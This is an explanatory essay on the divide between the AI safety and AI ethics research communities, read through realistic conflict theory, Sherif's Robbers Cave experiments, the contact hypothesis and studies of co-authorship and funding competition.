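# Realistic conflict, shared goals and intergroup contact between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

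## The two research communities and what reconciling them would mean

The AI safety and AI ethics research communities both study how artificial intelligence can do harm and how to prevent it. Safety researchers are concerned mainly with loss of control, misuse and catastrophic harm from capable AI systems. Ethics researchers are concerned mainly with bias, injustice, labour, accountability and other social harms. The two communities' aims overlap, but they have a record of quarrelling in public.

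Social psychologists have several theories of why groups become hostile to each other and what makes them stop. Realistic conflict theory traces hostility to competition for things the groups cannot both have. According to social identity theory, people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups, so they try to make those groups compare well with others. Work on superordinate goals concerns aims that both groups strongly want and neither can reach alone. The contact hypothesis is that meeting members of the other group, under certain conditions, reduces prejudice. Almost nobody has tested these theories on AI researchers, so applying them here mostly means inferring from studies of other groups. But researchers have measured how far apart the two communities are.

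### Origins and the 2023 quarrel

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates both organised fields to the mid-2010s. AI safety began with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and drew much of its motivation from Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on human extinction. AI ethics grew out of older work on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. It has two conferences of its own, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that the safety community has no peer-reviewed conference to itself. Its members often publish preprints and blog posts instead.

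The bad feeling between the two fields is older than their public dispute. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had recently started working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson had only just learned that the two fields were distinct, and he told the audience that they "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who places himself nearer the safety side, thinks the joke is exaggerated but not baseless.

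The dispute reached a much wider audience in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. More than 31,000 people signed. The first work cited in the letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a landmark AI ethics paper on the harms of large language models.

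On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), the four researchers who wrote the paper, replied to the letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed two years earlier, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But they called longtermism, the philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future, a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems already do. They also criticised the letter for leaving out exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Max Tegmark, the Future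 of Life Institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

In psychology, a person's ingroup is the group they see as their own, and an outgroup is one they see as other. Because the terms describe how a person sorts people, two researchers can disagree about who belongs where. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that they were not surprised by a letter of this kind from a longtermist organisation, but were dismayed by the number of computing professionals who had signed it. That reads as a complaint about people they had not yet counted as part of the outgroup.

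### Three things "reconciliation" can mean

Reconciling the two communities could mean joint action, such as signing the same letter or backing the same bill. It could also mean less hostility, with members liking and trusting each other more, or integrated research, which the communities would do together. People conflate these, but one can quite easily happen without the others.

One example of joint action is a 2023 statement against AI harms that Gebru signed alongside researchers from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. In 2024 she and Émile Torres published a long paper linking the safety community's intellectual roots to eugenics, which Häggström calls "grievance archaeology". There is little sign in print that signing the statement together softened anyone's views. The example is imperfect because the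 DeepMind signatories may not have been safety researchers.

Hostility can also be low between groups that don't act or work together. The safety researchers Häggström talks to almost never express annoyance at the work AI ethicists do, but they are frustrated when told to stop talking about their own work. He is describing only people he knows on one side of the dispute, but this kind of tolerance clearly doesn't require a joint letter or project.

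Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both use autoencoders, neural networks that learn compressed representations of data. Ethics researchers search these representations for bias, while safety researchers look for concepts that humans can interpret. A researcher could combine the two lines of work, integrating the research at least in content, without forming friendships or campaigning with anyone in the other field.

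Agreement on policy is separate from the three kinds of reconciliation. Gebru and her co-authors wanted watermarks, as did the people they were attacking, but this agreement led to none of the three that week.

### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship comes closest to a direct measure of integrated research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including the large machine learning meetings, FAccT and AIES. They listed by hand 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". They kept the papers that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to discard those not really about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

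The keywords also supplied the labels. Each paper's score was

safety matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches),

so that a paper with only safety words scored 1 and counted as pure safety, a paper with only ethics words scored 0 and counted as pure ethics, and anything between was mixed. The result was 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller then scored each author in the same way from all of that author's papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two. In that network 83.1% of co-authorship ties fell within one side. When they shuffled the labels at random, they almost never got a figure that high.

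The 83.1% figure makes the split sound sharper than it is. Of the 4,564 authors, 2,328 (51.0%) had a mixed record, while 27.0% were pure safety and 22.0% pure ethics. Yet Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as ties between authors devoted exclusively to one side or the other, and they do not explain how they treated the mixed authors. Their other figures narrow down the possibilities. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their ties with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. If there were 100 ties across the divide, those percentages would imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. The calculation therefore has no separate category for ties involving mixed authors. Either these authors were excluded, in which case the figure covers only the roughly half of authors who had worked on one side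 alone, or each was assigned to one side, in which case many "within-side" ties involve people who have worked on both.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because one stray keyword in one paper is enough to label an author mixed. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single phrase could plausibly match both. Prolific authors also have more chances to use a stray keyword. Among all 20,690 authors, most of whom had one paper, only 18.3% were mixed. Half the core researchers have used the vocabulary of both fields, but it is unknown how many have done serious work in both.

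Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships. For a safety researcher and an ethics researcher the share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, so there is a real gap. But the share was 23.6% for two safety researchers and only 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so some of the gap exists because ethics researchers are thinly connected to everyone, including one another. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, since most academic networks depend on a few well-connected people.

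### What papers do with the other field

Researchers in two communities that rarely co-author papers may still regard each other warmly, or they may hold each other in contempt. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring hostility because they looked at how papers treat the other side. They sorted 3,555 papers by source rather than by keyword. The ethics set is the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018 (1,775 papers). The safety set (1,780 papers) combines an existing collection of peer-reviewed work with publications from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

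Each paper received two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper that never mentions the other field gets 1, a passing citation gets 2, real discussion gets 3, and a paper mainly about the relationship between the fields gets 4. The integration score measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. A paper gets 1 if it stays inside its own field or treats the other only as an opponent to discredit, and 4 if it builds a joint framing, method or proposal that serves both. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, so combining the two scores gives four modes.

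| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Disengagement thus accounts for 95.4% of the papers, excluding 19 whose full text Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could not obtain. In their discussion, "disengagement" means a deliberate refusal to engage, but in the count it means only two low scores. A researcher who writes about backdoor attacks and has never thought about hiring discrimination is therefore counted the same way as one who has thought about it and wants nothing to do with it.

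OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna classified the papers. To check its judgments, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 drawn at random from the disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores where the reasons persuaded them, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. Because they had read the model's reasons, their revised scores were no longer independent, so the first two figures better indicate how far a new reader would agree with the model. The distinctions between the rare modes are therefore uncertain. The finding that most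 papers are disengaged is more secure, because even if the true count of engaged or integrated papers were double the 163 they found, more than 90% would still be disengaged.

The fields differ in how they engage with each other on the rare occasions when they meet. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control presume abilities deployed systems often lack. Safety papers were more likely to take a coexisting or bridging stance. They also mentioned the other field more often (40% against 25%), though mostly in passing. Häggström had a similar impression of the public debate, where he found that calls for the other side to back away came overwhelmingly from ethicists. The difference between the papers may partly reflect the kinds of work sampled rather than greater hostility among ethicists. Criticism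 of other people's framing is common at FAccT, while a technical paper on robustness offers few openings for it, and a safety researcher who wanted to attack ethicists would probably do so in an online post.

The two studies describe communities that are far more separate than hostile. Confrontational papers make up 0.9% of the total, and some of those reject an argument without showing dislike for the people who made it. This matters for what follows because most of the theories from social psychology are about hostility, and separation can have more ordinary causes. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruited mainly through a conference meant for both communities. They found that researchers with technical specialities collaborated less across disciplines and placed less value on research with human participants. If habits of training keep people apart, a remedy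 for animosity might succeed without changing the rate of co-authorship.

The hostility may occur mostly outside the papers these teams studied. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the quarrel is strongly evident on Twitter/X, at conferences, in the press and in public wagers between researchers. Roytburg and Miller counted only conference papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss social media and the forums where much safety discussion happens, such as LessWrong. Neither team collected documents like the pause letter or the reply to it. The small number of confrontational papers therefore does not show that hostility is rare elsewhere, since reviewers and editors tend to remove insults from papers.

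### Whether there are two camps at all

Both studies begin by dividing researchers or papers in two. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that this division is partly a stereotype. In the stereotype, one camp cares about present social harms, sees their roots as social and dismisses excitement about AI as hype. The other cares about extinction, sees the problem as technical and takes its philosophy from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources.

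They grant that the two communities have real underlying differences. The largest is probably over how likely people are to build AI agents they cannot control. The safety side thinks this will happen eventually if development continues, while the ethics side thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Many other disagreements follow from this one, including how to divide money and whether to believe that the other side is sincere. The communities also tend to differ in their values. Safety work leans towards the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future people, while ethics work leans towards those who are worst off now.

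People disagree about many other questions in AI, such as whether openly released models are dangerous or whether recent progress is a step change, and many hold combinations of views that fit neither the safety nor the ethics caricature. There are also other groups, including security professionals, open-source developers and the accelerationists who want AI built faster. The supposed safety and ethics camps both doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

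Some evidence for this comes from interviews and questionnaires with 37 signatories of the pause letter, which Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec reported in Communications of the ACM. Many were not primarily worried about existential risk and did not expect a pause. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, the power of large companies and the abusive conditions in which people label training data. These are close to the harms that Gebru and her co-authors accused the letter's writers of ignoring. The sample is tiny compared with the tens of thousands who signed, and people who agree to an interview may be more reflective than the rest. Still, a signature was often a poor guide to what the signatory believed.

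Bristow and colleagues also think the press and social media overstate the conflict, which is plausible, though they don't measure the overstatement. They worry that the belief in two camps will become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A researcher who holds it will sort colleagues into ingroup and outgroup, which can affect whom they trust or invite even if the camps were never that distinct. Bristow and colleagues seem to take this danger seriously, since they withheld some of their references to protect individuals and thanked none of their readers by name because the subject was too sensitive.

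## The Robbers Cave camp experiments

In the summer of 1954, Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish-born social psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, and his colleagues formed 22 boys who had never met into two hostile groups, then tried to make peace between them. The experiment, held at a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, is the best-known demonstration of realistic conflict theory and the classic evidence that superordinate goals reduce hostility. Psychology students usually learn only a few confident conclusions from it. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) gives a much fuller account and contains many of the reasons to doubt those conclusions.

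### Two groups made from strangers

Before the camp, Sherif sent his staff and some colleagues a three-stage plan to form two groups, produce friction between them, and then reduce it. He wanted boys whose backgrounds could not explain a quarrel, so the team picked healthy boys of about eleven who did well at school, had no record of social trouble, and came from settled, middle-class Protestant families. Staff divided the boys by judgement rather than at random because Sherif and colleagues planned to match the two groups on athletic ability and other skills needed at the camp.

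The two groups of eleven boys lived apart for about a week. Each group had to do things that no boy could do alone, such as carrying a canoe overland or making a meal from bulk ingredients. By the end of the week each had a leader, favourite places and customs, and in the last days they named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Two homesick Eagles went home, leaving nine in that group. Researchers posing as counsellors spent at least twelve hours a day with each group and wrote their notes out of the boys' sight.

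Some ill feeling arose before any contest. When the Rattlers first heard other boys playing on the baseball diamond, which they considered theirs, they wanted to run the boys off. An Eagle who heard the Rattlers playing in the distance called them a racial slur, though he had never seen them. Realistic conflict theory can explain the Rattlers' reaction, since both groups wanted the field, but it explains the Eagle's less easily.

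### The tournament

Staff then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, tent-pitching and other contests. The winning group would get a trophy, and each of its members would get a medal and a four-bladed knife. Realistic conflict theory is about situations like this, in which one group can have the prizes only if the other goes without.

The day before the first game, a boy whom Sherif and colleagues call Myers suggested that the Eagles might make friends with the other team. Just before the game, the insults started, and Myers called one of the Rattlers "Dirty Shirt". The winners still gave three cheers for the losers for a couple of days, but on the first evening the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag after losing a tug-of-war. The Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag in return, raided their cabin at night with darkened faces and took a pair of jeans, which they painted with the words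 "The Last of the Eagles". The next morning the Eagles wrecked the Rattlers' cabin and filled socks with rocks in case of a counter-attack. When the Eagles won the tournament, the Rattlers stole the knives and medals, and staff had to stop the fighting. By then neither group wanted to eat in the same hall as the other.

The rivalry also seems to have affected the boys' sense of time. The main part of one tug-of-war, which the Eagles almost won, lasted 48 minutes. When observers asked each boy afterward how long it had lasted, the median estimate was 30 minutes among the Eagles and an hour among the Rattlers, and the two groups' estimates did not overlap. But the Rattlers were also exhausted, which may account for much of the difference.

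Staff did a lot to keep the rivalry going. They adjusted the points for events that only they judged, such as cabin inspection, so that both groups would hope to win until the last day. They rigged the final treasure hunt so that the Eagles would win, because they feared that a group already down to nine members would break up if it lost. They also timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would reach the field first and find their burnt flag. Sherif and colleagues reported all of this openly.

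### Seven failed meetings

Sherif had predicted that contact alone would do little to reduce the tension, and he tested this first. In less than two days, staff brought the groups together seven times, for between fifteen minutes and about an hour each time. Two of these meetings were tests run by the researchers, and the others were three meals, a showing of two short films, and a session with firecrackers on the Fourth of July.

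None of the contact situations helped, and the boys kept to their own groups throughout. Most of the Rattlers dropped their pencils when one of them noticed that the brand was called "Eagle". At the last of the three meals, the boys threw rolls and mashed potato for eight or ten minutes.

This was a weak test of contact. The boys had just spent days raiding each other's cabins, and the staff left them alone together at each meeting. The food throwing shows how angry boys behave under those conditions. The plan had called for occasions where open hostility would be out of place, such as a birthday party for an outsider. Gordon Allport's version of the contact hypothesis, which also dates from 1954, requires much more than being in the same room.

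### Water, a film and a truck

For the rest of the stage Sherif had two hypotheses. The first was that hostile groups will cooperate when they face a goal that both find compelling and neither can reach alone. He did not expect a single shared task to be enough, and his second hypothesis was that tension falls further each time the groups cooperate on such a goal.

The first task was to restore the water supply. On the morning of the lunchtime food fight, staff cut off the water at a tank more than a mile from camp, put boulders over the valve and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. That afternoon they told the boys that it would take about 25 people to find the fault. Each search party came from a single group, but all of them ended up at the tank, and most of the boys were thirsty. For about 45 minutes Rattlers and Eagles took turns at the sacking and offered each other knives and advice,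 until a member of staff finished the job with wrenches. Boys who lost interest went off together to catch lizards. The two groups had worked together and even shown some friendliness, but their hostility had not lastingly fallen. At supper that evening they were throwing things at each other again.

The next day staff offered to get *Treasure Island*, which would cost $15, more than the camp could pay. Each group agreed to give $3.50, although this meant each of the nine Eagles paid more than each of the eleven Rattlers. The groups mostly sat apart during the film.

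The biggest changes came two days later, on an overnight trip to a lake 60 miles away. A truck that was about to fetch lunch appeared not to start. The boys tied their tug-of-war rope to it and pulled, at first more or less as two teams and then fully mixed. Senior Eagles had just decided they would rather cook separately from the Rattlers, but the main dish was a single eight-pound tin of uncut meat, and the boys began preparing it together while still arguing about whether to. When the truck stalled again before supper, they needed little discussion. On the last evening the groups put on skits for each other, and most of the boys wanted to go home on one bus. On the way the Rattlers spent five dollars of prize money on malted milk for everyone.

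The groups never really needed to cooperate. The truck worked, and the staff had caused the water shortage. Sherif and colleagues' plan required only that each group depend on the other or believe that it did.

### How far opinions moved

After the tournament and again at the end of the camp, the researchers asked the boys to name their friends and the boys they disliked most, and to say how well certain words fitted the other group. According to Bazar, in *Journey to Robbers Cave*, the words included "brave", "friendly", "sneaky" and "stinkers".

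| Measure | Rattlers: after conflict | Rattlers: end of camp | Eagles: after conflict | Eagles: end of camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends chosen from the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Most disliked boys who were in the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Most unfavourable ratings of the other group | 21.2% | 1.5% | 36.5% | 5.6% |
| All unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |

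These large changes are based on small numbers. Eleven Rattlers each rated the Eagles on six traits, for 66 ratings in total, so the fall from 21.2% to 1.5% is a fall from 14 ratings to one. The friendship figures also contain a slip, since Sherif and colleagues counted 15 choices of Rattlers among the Eagles' 56, which would be 26.8%, not 23.2%. They reported that the changes in the ratings were highly significant, but their test treated every rating as independent, even though each boy had supplied several.

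If the boys had ignored group membership when naming friends and boys they disliked, about 58% of an Eagle's choices would have been Rattlers, since he had 8 fellow Eagles and 11 Rattlers to choose from. About 47% of a Rattler's choices would have been Eagles. Compared with these figures, the boys' friendships still followed group lines at the end, especially among the Eagles. But group membership had mostly stopped being a reason for disliking someone, and the Rattlers were now less likely than chance would predict to name an Eagle as a boy they disliked.

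Not everyone came to support joint activities. Mason, the Eagles' best athlete, had replaced their first leader during the tournament and led the attempted revenge for the Rattlers' last raid. He made friends with individual Rattlers but kept saying that the Eagles should do things by themselves. The other Eagles followed him less and less, and he lost his position as leader.

### Other explanations for the peace

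The boys reconciled, but the experiment cannot establish that the shared goals were the cause. It had no comparison groups that got more time without tasks, and none that did the tasks before the meetings. Contact alone was tried for less than two days, straight after the raids. The shared tasks began later, when the tournament was further in the past, and lasted most of a week, including an exciting trip away from the places the boys had fought over. Perhaps eleven-year-olds simply lose interest in a feud once they stop competing.

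The food fights stopped the morning after the water task, when the cook asked the boys to end them because cleaning up was taking so long that she would not be able to cook such good meals. Sherif and colleagues say her appeal worked, so the change may not have been an effect of cooperation. No adult had made such a request during the seven meetings.

The staff also brought a possible enemy into the first task. While the water was running out, they told the boys that vandals had tampered with the system in the past, so that the boys would not blame the staff. When they later announced that the supply had failed, they mentioned only a leak, the pump or the tank as possible causes. But the boys then found sacking jammed into a tap and boulders on a valve, and could naturally have suspected vandals. Sherif had used a common enemy in his first camp in 1949 and deliberately avoided one here, so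 the vandal story was an awkward addition. It probably doesn't explain the overall result, because the hostility was back within hours of the water task, and nobody blamed an outsider for the price of the film or the state of the truck.

Another weakness is that the people measuring the result knew what was expected. The observers who had lived with each group also interviewed the boys about their friends. After the seventh meeting, one of them wrote that contact "without the introduction of superordinate goals" was going to be insufficient. He was using the hypothesis's terms, though no one had yet tested whether such goals would help.

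### The 1953 camp and Gina Perry's critique

Sherif had tried a similar experiment a year earlier at Middle Grove in upstate New York, and it failed. The boys spent their first days together and made friends before staff divided them into Panthers and Pythons. Gina Perry, a psychologist and writer who went through Sherif's archive and interviewed some of the former campers, reports in *The view from the boys* (2014) that the boys resented losing their new friends and that both teams accused the staff of favouritism. When the winners of one game congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship, a counsellor called them "soft". Some staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. The boys kept settling these incidents peacefully, according to *Them and Us* (2018), the Dublin Review of Books' review of Perry's book *The Lost Boys*. Then one of them found a staff notebook,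 which confirmed a rumour that the camp was an experiment in which they were expected to fight.

Sherif and colleagues explained in two sentences that the study had to end because the friction had come to be attributed to the camp administration. In later accounts, Bazar notes, Sherif wrote of "unfavorable conditions" and errors of judgement, and it was only in 1995 that Frances Cherry drew attention again to what his early footnotes had admitted.

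The failure counts against the theory as well as against Sherif's candour. The Middle Grove boys did not turn on each other despite a tournament and plenty of provocation. Competition was evidently not enough when the competitors had friends on the other side and shared a code of fair play. Sherif dropped the days of mixing for 1954. He wrote in his plan that the earlier camps had already answered the question they were designed for, whether groups form merely out of existing friendships. The reviewer of Perry's book gives a less flattering reason, that the mixing had made the boys too friendly, and both reasons may be true.

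Perry's criticisms of Robbers Cave itself are mostly about the adults. O. J. Harvey, who organised the camp, told her that staff had deliberately let the Eagles win. He had also looked for athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* does not include athleticism in its list of selection criteria. Staff were present while the boys planned raids and took photographs during them, and boys who look to adults for guidance may well take silence as permission. According to the original report, an Eagle "found matches" to burn the flag, but Perry says that staff supplied them. She also repeats Michael Billig's 1976 argument that the staff were a third group at the camps, and the most powerful one.

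Herbert Kelman, who had worked on the 1953 camp and then left, thought that the team had steered the boys into conflict and back out again. Perry goes further and, by Mundell's account of her book, holds that the team intervened too much for Robbers Cave to count as an experiment at all. That seems the wrong objection, since experimenters are supposed to intervene. But the team intervened in ways unrelated to its hypothesis and did not report all of them. Competition for a few knives may make boys hostile only if the adults nearby also decline to stop the fighting.

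Nobody has cleared Sherif of these charges, but he and his colleagues did disclose the juggled scores and the fixed treasure hunt. They also warned that even a counsellor's silence could influence the boys, and that eleven-year-olds are not adults. The critique also has limits. Perry (2018) says in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* that she added some dialogue and inferred some feelings in her book, and that she could speak only to the men she could find who were willing to talk. Their memories were often hazy, but what they did remember agreed surprisingly well with the official record. The Dublin Review of Books piece strongly criticises Sherif's methods but says his theory may still be right.

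Perry's evidence weakens the account of how the hostility began more than the account of how it ended. But if adults pushed the boys into a fight that many of them disliked, the hostility may have ended because the boys needed only an excuse to stop. The same tasks might do much less to reconcile people who have quarrelled for their own reasons.

### Camps in Lebanon and England

Other researchers have run or observed similar camps, with mixed results. Lutfy Diab repeated the experiment with 18 boys from Beirut. Tycholiz reports in *Realistic conflict theory (RCT)* that Diab's two groups, the Blue Ghosts and the Red Genies, each had five Christians and four Muslims, and that fighting broke out between the groups, not between the religions. This supports Sherif's account of how hostility starts. The new rivalry apparently mattered more than a religious division the boys had grown up with,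 at least at a camp that sorted them by team.

In a study published in 1983, Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer observed an English scout troop at its annual camp, where the patrols competed but the boys already knew each other well. The competition did not lead to the kind of hostility seen at Robbers Cave. Together with Middle Grove, this suggests that rivalry is much more dangerous between strangers, although the scouts also differed from Sherif's boys in other ways, including their leaders and traditions.

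### How researchers differ from the boys

AI researchers fall somewhere between Sherif's strangers and the English scouts in how well they know each other. About half of the core authors Roytburg and Miller counted had used the vocabulary of both fields, whereas no boy at Robbers Cave belonged to both groups. But most of the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined had almost no connection to the other field, so many members of the two communities may know each other no better than the Rattlers and Eagles did.

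A more important difference is that the boys disagreed about nothing except which group was better. Sherif had chosen them so that they would have no other grounds for a quarrel, and staff assigned them to groups. Researchers choose their field, often because of what they already believe. Working together might make them like each other more without settling the disagreements that Bristow and colleagues describe, such as the one over how likely uncontrollable AI agents are.

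Sherif also had more control over the boys than anyone has over researchers. He decided when they ate, where they slept and whether they had water, and he could stage another emergency whenever the effect of the last one wore off. Boys who disliked the arrangement could not easily leave, whereas researchers can ignore a joint project. A researcher whose reputation rests on the quarrel, as Mason's did, may be able to keep an audience by continuing it.

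The boys could also reach their goals quickly, since they were thirsty or hungry and could drink or eat within an hour or two. Researchers would more often be working towards something like a law or a safety standard, which takes months or years and may never come. The observations at Robbers Cave end at the bus station in Oklahoma City, so they don't show whether the boys' goodwill would have lasted that long.

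Sherif had also ended the tournament before he tried to make peace, so nobody knows whether pulling a truck together would have reconciled boys who were still competing. AI safety and AI ethics researchers who compete for grants or public attention would still be competing while they cooperated.

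## Competition over attention, money and influence

Sherif designed the tournament at Robbers Cave around what the American psychologist Donald Campbell later named realistic conflict theory, in 1965. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) quote Campbell's summary of the theory: "real conflict of group interests causes intergroup conflict". In a 1966 book, Sherif started from what he called the functional relations between groups, roughly whether one group's success helps or hinders the other's.

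Written out as an argument, the theory has four steps:

1. Two groups want the same good, and there is not enough of it for both.
2. What one group gains, the other loses.
3. The members of the groups see that this is so.
4. They therefore become hostile to each other.

Tajfel and Turner give power, prestige and wealth as examples of the scarce resources groups compete for. AI researchers might compete for grants, newspaper coverage, legislators' time, seats on advisory bodies or the best students. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide between the two communities as a struggle over how to allocate scarce resources such as attention and funding. Their definition assumes that the communities compete, which is part of what an explanation based on realistic conflict theory would have to show.

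Realistic group conflict theory predicts tension between two groups that want the same thing only if giving it to one leaves too little for the other. In the example from BCcampus' *Realistic Group Conflict Theory*, two groups forage in the same place but have no reason to fight, because there is enough food for both.

Groups can also have incompatible goals without competing for a resource. Suppose one group wants governments to license the most powerful AI models, and the other thinks licences would protect the largest companies from competition. Doubling both groups' grants would not make them any less opposed. Some technical aims conflict in a similar way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that it is harder to make a system learn both robustly and privately than to achieve either alone, and a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups.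 Researchers can sometimes design methods that avoid such conflicts, but more funding alone will not resolve them.

### Real and perceived competition

People can compete without noticing, or wrongly believe that they are competing. Tajfel and Turner consider the view that conflicts of interest cause hostility only when people perceive them. To perceive such a conflict, a group has to compare its situation with the other group's, and some psychologists think that groups mainly compare themselves with similar groups. AI safety and AI ethics researchers talk to the same journalists and legislators about the same technology. This similarity might explain why ethics researchers complain about AI safety and not about cancer research, which receives far more public money than either field.

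Later research has concentrated on perceived threat. In *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples, Riek, Mania and Gaertner (2006) found that people who felt more threatened by an outgroup also had more negative attitudes towards it. This held for five kinds of threat. The literature they reviewed covers realistic threats, to things like a group's money or power, and symbolic threats, to its values. The strength of some of the relationships depended on the outgroup's status.

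Causation could run either way in a correlation of this kind, since people who already dislike a group may be more likely to see it as a threat. But there is some experimental evidence that perceived threat leads to dislike. Students who read that an immigrant group posed both realistic and symbolic threats had more negative attitudes towards it than students who read about one kind of threat or neither. A group's actual size can matter less than one would expect. In Germany, the actual proportion of immigrants did not predict how negative people's attitudes towards immigrants were.

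None of these participants were AI researchers, and an immigrant group is a very different outgroup from a rival research field. But the distinction between the two kinds of threat is easy to apply to AI researchers. An ethics researcher may think that safety research takes money from her field, and may also think, as Gebru and her co-authors do, that the philosophy behind it is dangerous. More funding for her field might ease the first worry without affecting the second.

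The emphasis on perception makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute. If complaints about safety research are the only evidence that ethics researchers feel they are competing, perceived competition cannot also explain those complaints. Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would ask researchers what they think they are losing and separately measure how they feel about the other community.

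### When a larger budget changes the prediction

Häggström points out that attention to one field could either harm or help the other, depending on whether the pool they share is fixed. Suppose a foundation has $100 million for research on the harms of AI and splits it equally between safety and ethics. Then a widely reported warning about extinction draws public attention to safety, and the foundation raises safety's share to 60%. If the total stays at $100 million, ethics loses $10 million, but if the total grows beyond $125 million, ethics receives more than it did before.

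| What happens to the budget | Total | Safety | Ethics | Change for ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | $100m | $50m | $50m | none |
| It stays fixed | $100m | $60m | $40m | −$10m |
| It grows a little | $110m | $66m | $44m | −$6m |
| It grows a lot | $150m | $90m | $60m | +$10m |

With a fixed budget, ethics researchers lose exactly what safety researchers gain. They have good reason to wish the warning had never appeared, and realistic conflict theory predicts hostility. In the last row, the publicity persuades the foundation that AI in general deserves more money. Ethics researchers end up $10 million better off, so they should welcome the publicity. If the foundation responds to ethics headlines in the same way, each field benefits from the other's success and the theory predicts friendly relations.

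The row in between shows that a larger total budget doesn't guarantee more money for ethics. Ethics' share has fallen from 50% to 40%, so the total has to rise by more than a quarter (50 ÷ 40 = 1.25) before ethics funding increases.

Ethics researchers might resent even the last outcome. Their field used to receive as much as safety and now receives $30 million less, so a researcher who looks at shares instead of totals will see a defeat. The reason the budget grew also matters. Suppose excitement about a new chatbot would have led the foundation to raise its budget to $150 million even without the extinction warning. An equal split would then have given ethics $75 million. The $60 million it received is $15 million less than that, although it is more than ethics has ever had.

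### The distraction argument

Many AI ethics researchers believe that they are in something like the fixed-budget case. They usually complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. The editorial, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Häggström quotes a 2024 version of the complaint, in which AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room".

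Ethics researchers' grievances extend beyond newspaper coverage. According to Bristow and colleagues, they see the safety side as better organised and better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some had struggled for years to get attention and funding for work on algorithmic harm, then watched companies that had punished such work adopt the language of existential risk. Safety researchers sometimes dispute that the imbalance exists.

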